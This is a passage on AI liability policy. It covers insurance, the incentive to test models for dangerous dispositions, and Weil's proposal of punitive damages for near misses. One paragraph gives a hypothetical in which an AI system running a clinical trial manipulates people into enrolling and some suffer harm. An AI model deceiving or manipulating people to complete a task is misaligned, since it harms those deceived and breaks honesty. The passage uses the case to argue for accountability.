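Liability rules have little effect on a company that cannot pay the damages. Suppose the $50 million of expected harm is a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster, and the developer is worth $200 million. Even if the developer knows about the disposition and is strictly liable, it can lose only the $200 million, so it expects to pay 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million. The fix costs $15 million, so the developer will not install it and has no reason to pay for the test either.

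Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 billion would charge about $50 million for the unfixed model and $5 million for the fixed one, so the developer would save money by installing the fix. But insurers would need to tell the two models apart and estimate the largest loss a model could cause. Weil thinks this will require better evaluations than developers have now.

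Insurance can also make ignorance more attractive, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle show. Under strict liability, the developer in the original example could skip the test and pay a fixed $10 million for full cover. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of spending only $1 million and a 20% chance of spending $21 million on the test, the fix and the insurance. Testing costs less on average, so a large company would test. A small company that could not survive a $21 million bill might prefer the fixed cost. Insurers could counter this by charging untested developers more or refusing to cover them. They also often raise premiums after claims, which preserves some of the incentive to be careful.

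Some disasters would be too large even for insurers to cover. To address this, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for near misses. In one of his examples, a drug company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit them honestly. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. Their losses are small enough to compensate, but the system has deceived people in a way that nobody intended, and a more capable one might do the same with far worse results. The company would pay for the harm and for having risked a catastrophe.

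Whether this works depends on how many near misses there are. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one incident, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in principle charge developers for the whole risk, $10 billion at a time, but with only ten, courts could charge for just 1% of it.

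The proposal also restores the incentive not to test for danger. The award would depend on how much worse the incident could have been, and the developer's own evaluations would often be the best evidence of that. A company that had measured the danger precisely could owe more than one that had not, unless courts presumed the worst about companies that did not test. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for new medicines.
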